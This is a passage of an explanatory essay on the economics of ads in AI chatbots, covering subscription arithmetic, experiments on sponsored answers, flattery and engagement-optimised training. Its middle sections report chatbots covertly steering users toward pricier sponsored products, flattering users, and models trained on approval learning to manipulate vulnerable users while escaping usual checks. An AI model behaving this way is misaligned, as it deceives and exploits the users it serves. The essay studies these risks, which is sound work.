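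The cost of answering the current question doesn't affect the comparison, since the lab pays it either way. Inference costs matter because they change what the user's future is worth. Imagine someone who will subscribe after one more month without ads. If the lab shows them ads this month, they subscribe a month later. The lab loses a month of profit on the subscription and has to pay for another month of free use. Leaving aside discounting and the chance that the user quits, ads are worth showing only if:

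**monthly ad revenue ≥ subscription price – cost of serving a subscriber + cost of serving a free user**

| Monthly costs, with a $20 subscription | Ad revenue needed per month |
|---|---|
| Subscriber $7, free user $0.40 | $13.40 |
| Subscriber $7, free user $2 | $15.00 |
| Subscriber $15, free user $0.40 | $5.40 |

When free users cost more to serve, the lab has more reason to limit ads and turn those users into subscribers. When subscribers cost more to serve, the lab gains less from each new subscription, so it shows more ads. Higher free-tier costs have the opposite effect for users who will never subscribe, because the lab loses less if ads drive them away.

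ChatGPT's ads earn about 25 cents per user a month at the post-Cyber Monday rate. With the costs in the first row, a month of ads would lose money if it led one in every 54 users who saw them to delay subscribing by a month. But some people might subscribe because the ads annoy them, and the model allows for that too. OpenAI could measure which effect is stronger by comparing users who see ads with similar users who don't. It has reported only that its measures of trust haven't fallen and that few people dismiss the ads.

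The lab should also show fewer ads when rivals improve, because users leave more easily, and more ads when rivals get worse. If Gemini starts showing ads, for example, people who dislike them will have one fewer alternative, so OpenAI could show more without losing as many users.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated 500 users over 20 periods. Showing ads with every answer brought in money early but drove users away. Never showing ads produced the most subscribers but had the highest short-term cost. The best policy lay in between, and a lab that began with many ads couldn't fully repair the damage by removing them later. The simulation used no data from real users, so these results depend on its assumptions that ads drive people away and good answers win subscribers. It also assumes that the lab never changes an answer to please an advertiser.

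### What happens when sponsors get into the answer

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, published in 2026, Francesco Salvi and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot does promote products in its answers. They asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, having secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. People using the search engine, which gave those books better placement, chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, barely more than chance. Among people whose chatbot tried to persuade them to choose a sponsored book, 61.2% did. Most didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them, and a "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce the effect.

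In an earlier experiment, *GenAI Advertising*, Brian Tang and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot with no ads, with labelled ads or with unlabelled ads woven into its answers. People struggled to spot the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive.

Models will also favour a sponsor at the user's expense if their instructions give them a reason to. Addison Wu and colleagues tested this in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026). In 83% of trials, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative. When the user had already decided to buy something else, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored option in 94% of trials. The models' behaviour varied with how rich the user seemed to be.

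These three studies are good evidence that sponsored answers would work and that many people wouldn't notice. They don't test ChatGPT's current design, which places the ad below an answer that no sponsor has paid to change, but they suggest how much money a lab gives up by keeping ads separate from its answers. In the book experiment, persuasion raised the share of sponsored choices by about 41 percentage points over chance, compared with 2 points for better placement in search. A lab under pressure from investors and disappointed advertisers would be strongly tempted to let sponsors influence its answers.

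### Flattery and time spent

Research on flattery addresses a different problem, which can arise without ads. The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI later said that training on users' ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. ChatGPT had no ads at the time, so ordinary competition for users was enough to cause the mistake.

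People seem to return to a chatbot that flatters them. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives. Flattering answers left people more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. Participants still rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

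Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, has shown that a company can train for engagement. For the 2023 paper *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, its researchers trained a separate model to predict which of the chatbot's replies would keep people talking. The chatbot wrote several replies and sent the one with the highest score. In trials on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations grew up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users came back. The chatbot used the same small language model throughout, so the company increased engagement without making the underlying model more capable.

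Training on approval can have worse effects. In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained small models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate those users. When only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to pick them out and treated the rest normally. The usual checks could miss this behaviour, though real users may not react as the simulated ones did.

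There is therefore strong evidence that optimising for approval or engagement can distort a model, including one failure in a product with hundreds of millions of users. This evidence bears only indirectly on advertising, because a lab that wants more subscribers, or higher user numbers to show investors, already has a reason to train this way. Ads would make such training more profitable once an extra message earned more than it cost.

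### The case for ads

Altman's main argument is that many people want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay for it, according to Tom's Guide's *People want to use a lot of AI*. Subscriptions suit these people badly. The Go plan costs $96 a year, about 19 times what it cost to serve the average free user in 2025. Someone willing to pay $10 a year has no plan to buy, but ads can bring in a similar amount from their use. Free accounts with ads could also have higher usage limits than free accounts that depend on investor funding.

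The drawback is that people who can't pay see the ads. If ads ever began to affect answers, those people would get the biased ones.

Search engines are the closest precedent. In 1998 Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, warned that ad-funded search engines would favour advertisers over users (Ara, 2025). Google later became ad-funded itself, and billions of people have found it useful. Altman has said he thought Google was the best thing on the internet even when it had lots of ads, though he feels it has got worse. Search users can fairly easily skip an ad and choose another link, but a chatbot often gives a single recommendation, so its users have less to compare it with.

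Ad money can also pay for research that has nothing to do with ads. Google's advertising business, which brings in about $265 billion a year, paid for the researchers who published the transformer in 2017, the design behind almost all of today's chatbots. It also paid for most of the work of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 and which later predicted the structures of proteins. But Google had large profits to spend on research, while OpenAI's ads don't yet cover the cost of its free users.

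Google's history also suggests ads can affect which research reaches the public. Google had the transformer for five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but hadn't released its own chatbot to the general public. Some people blame its fear of losing search ad revenue, but its worries about false or offensive answers are an equally plausible reason.

### Whether ads would redirect research

An ad-funded lab would have more reason to work on remembering users, predicting what they will buy, making answers cheaper to produce and helping people shop. Much of this work would be useful even without ads. An agent that can compare products and complete a purchase needs many of the same skills as one that does office work, and cheap inference helps researchers as well as advertisers. Work on predicting clicks is less likely to be useful outside advertising.

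There is little direct evidence of such a shift. The Google DeepMind job listing shows that a leading research lab is hiring for ads, but one vacancy doesn't indicate how many researchers will move. OpenAI hasn't published how many of its staff or chips work on ads. Its roughly $0.9 billion of ad revenue in 2026 is less than 5% of the $19.2 billion it spent on research and development in 2025. Businesses, which mostly pay to get work done, provide over half of its revenue.

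That could change if other sales stay flat. Forlini reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue hardly grew in October and November, while its ad business grew quickly. If ads reached $15 billion a year and other revenue stayed at about $47 billion, advertisers would supply about a quarter of OpenAI's revenue.
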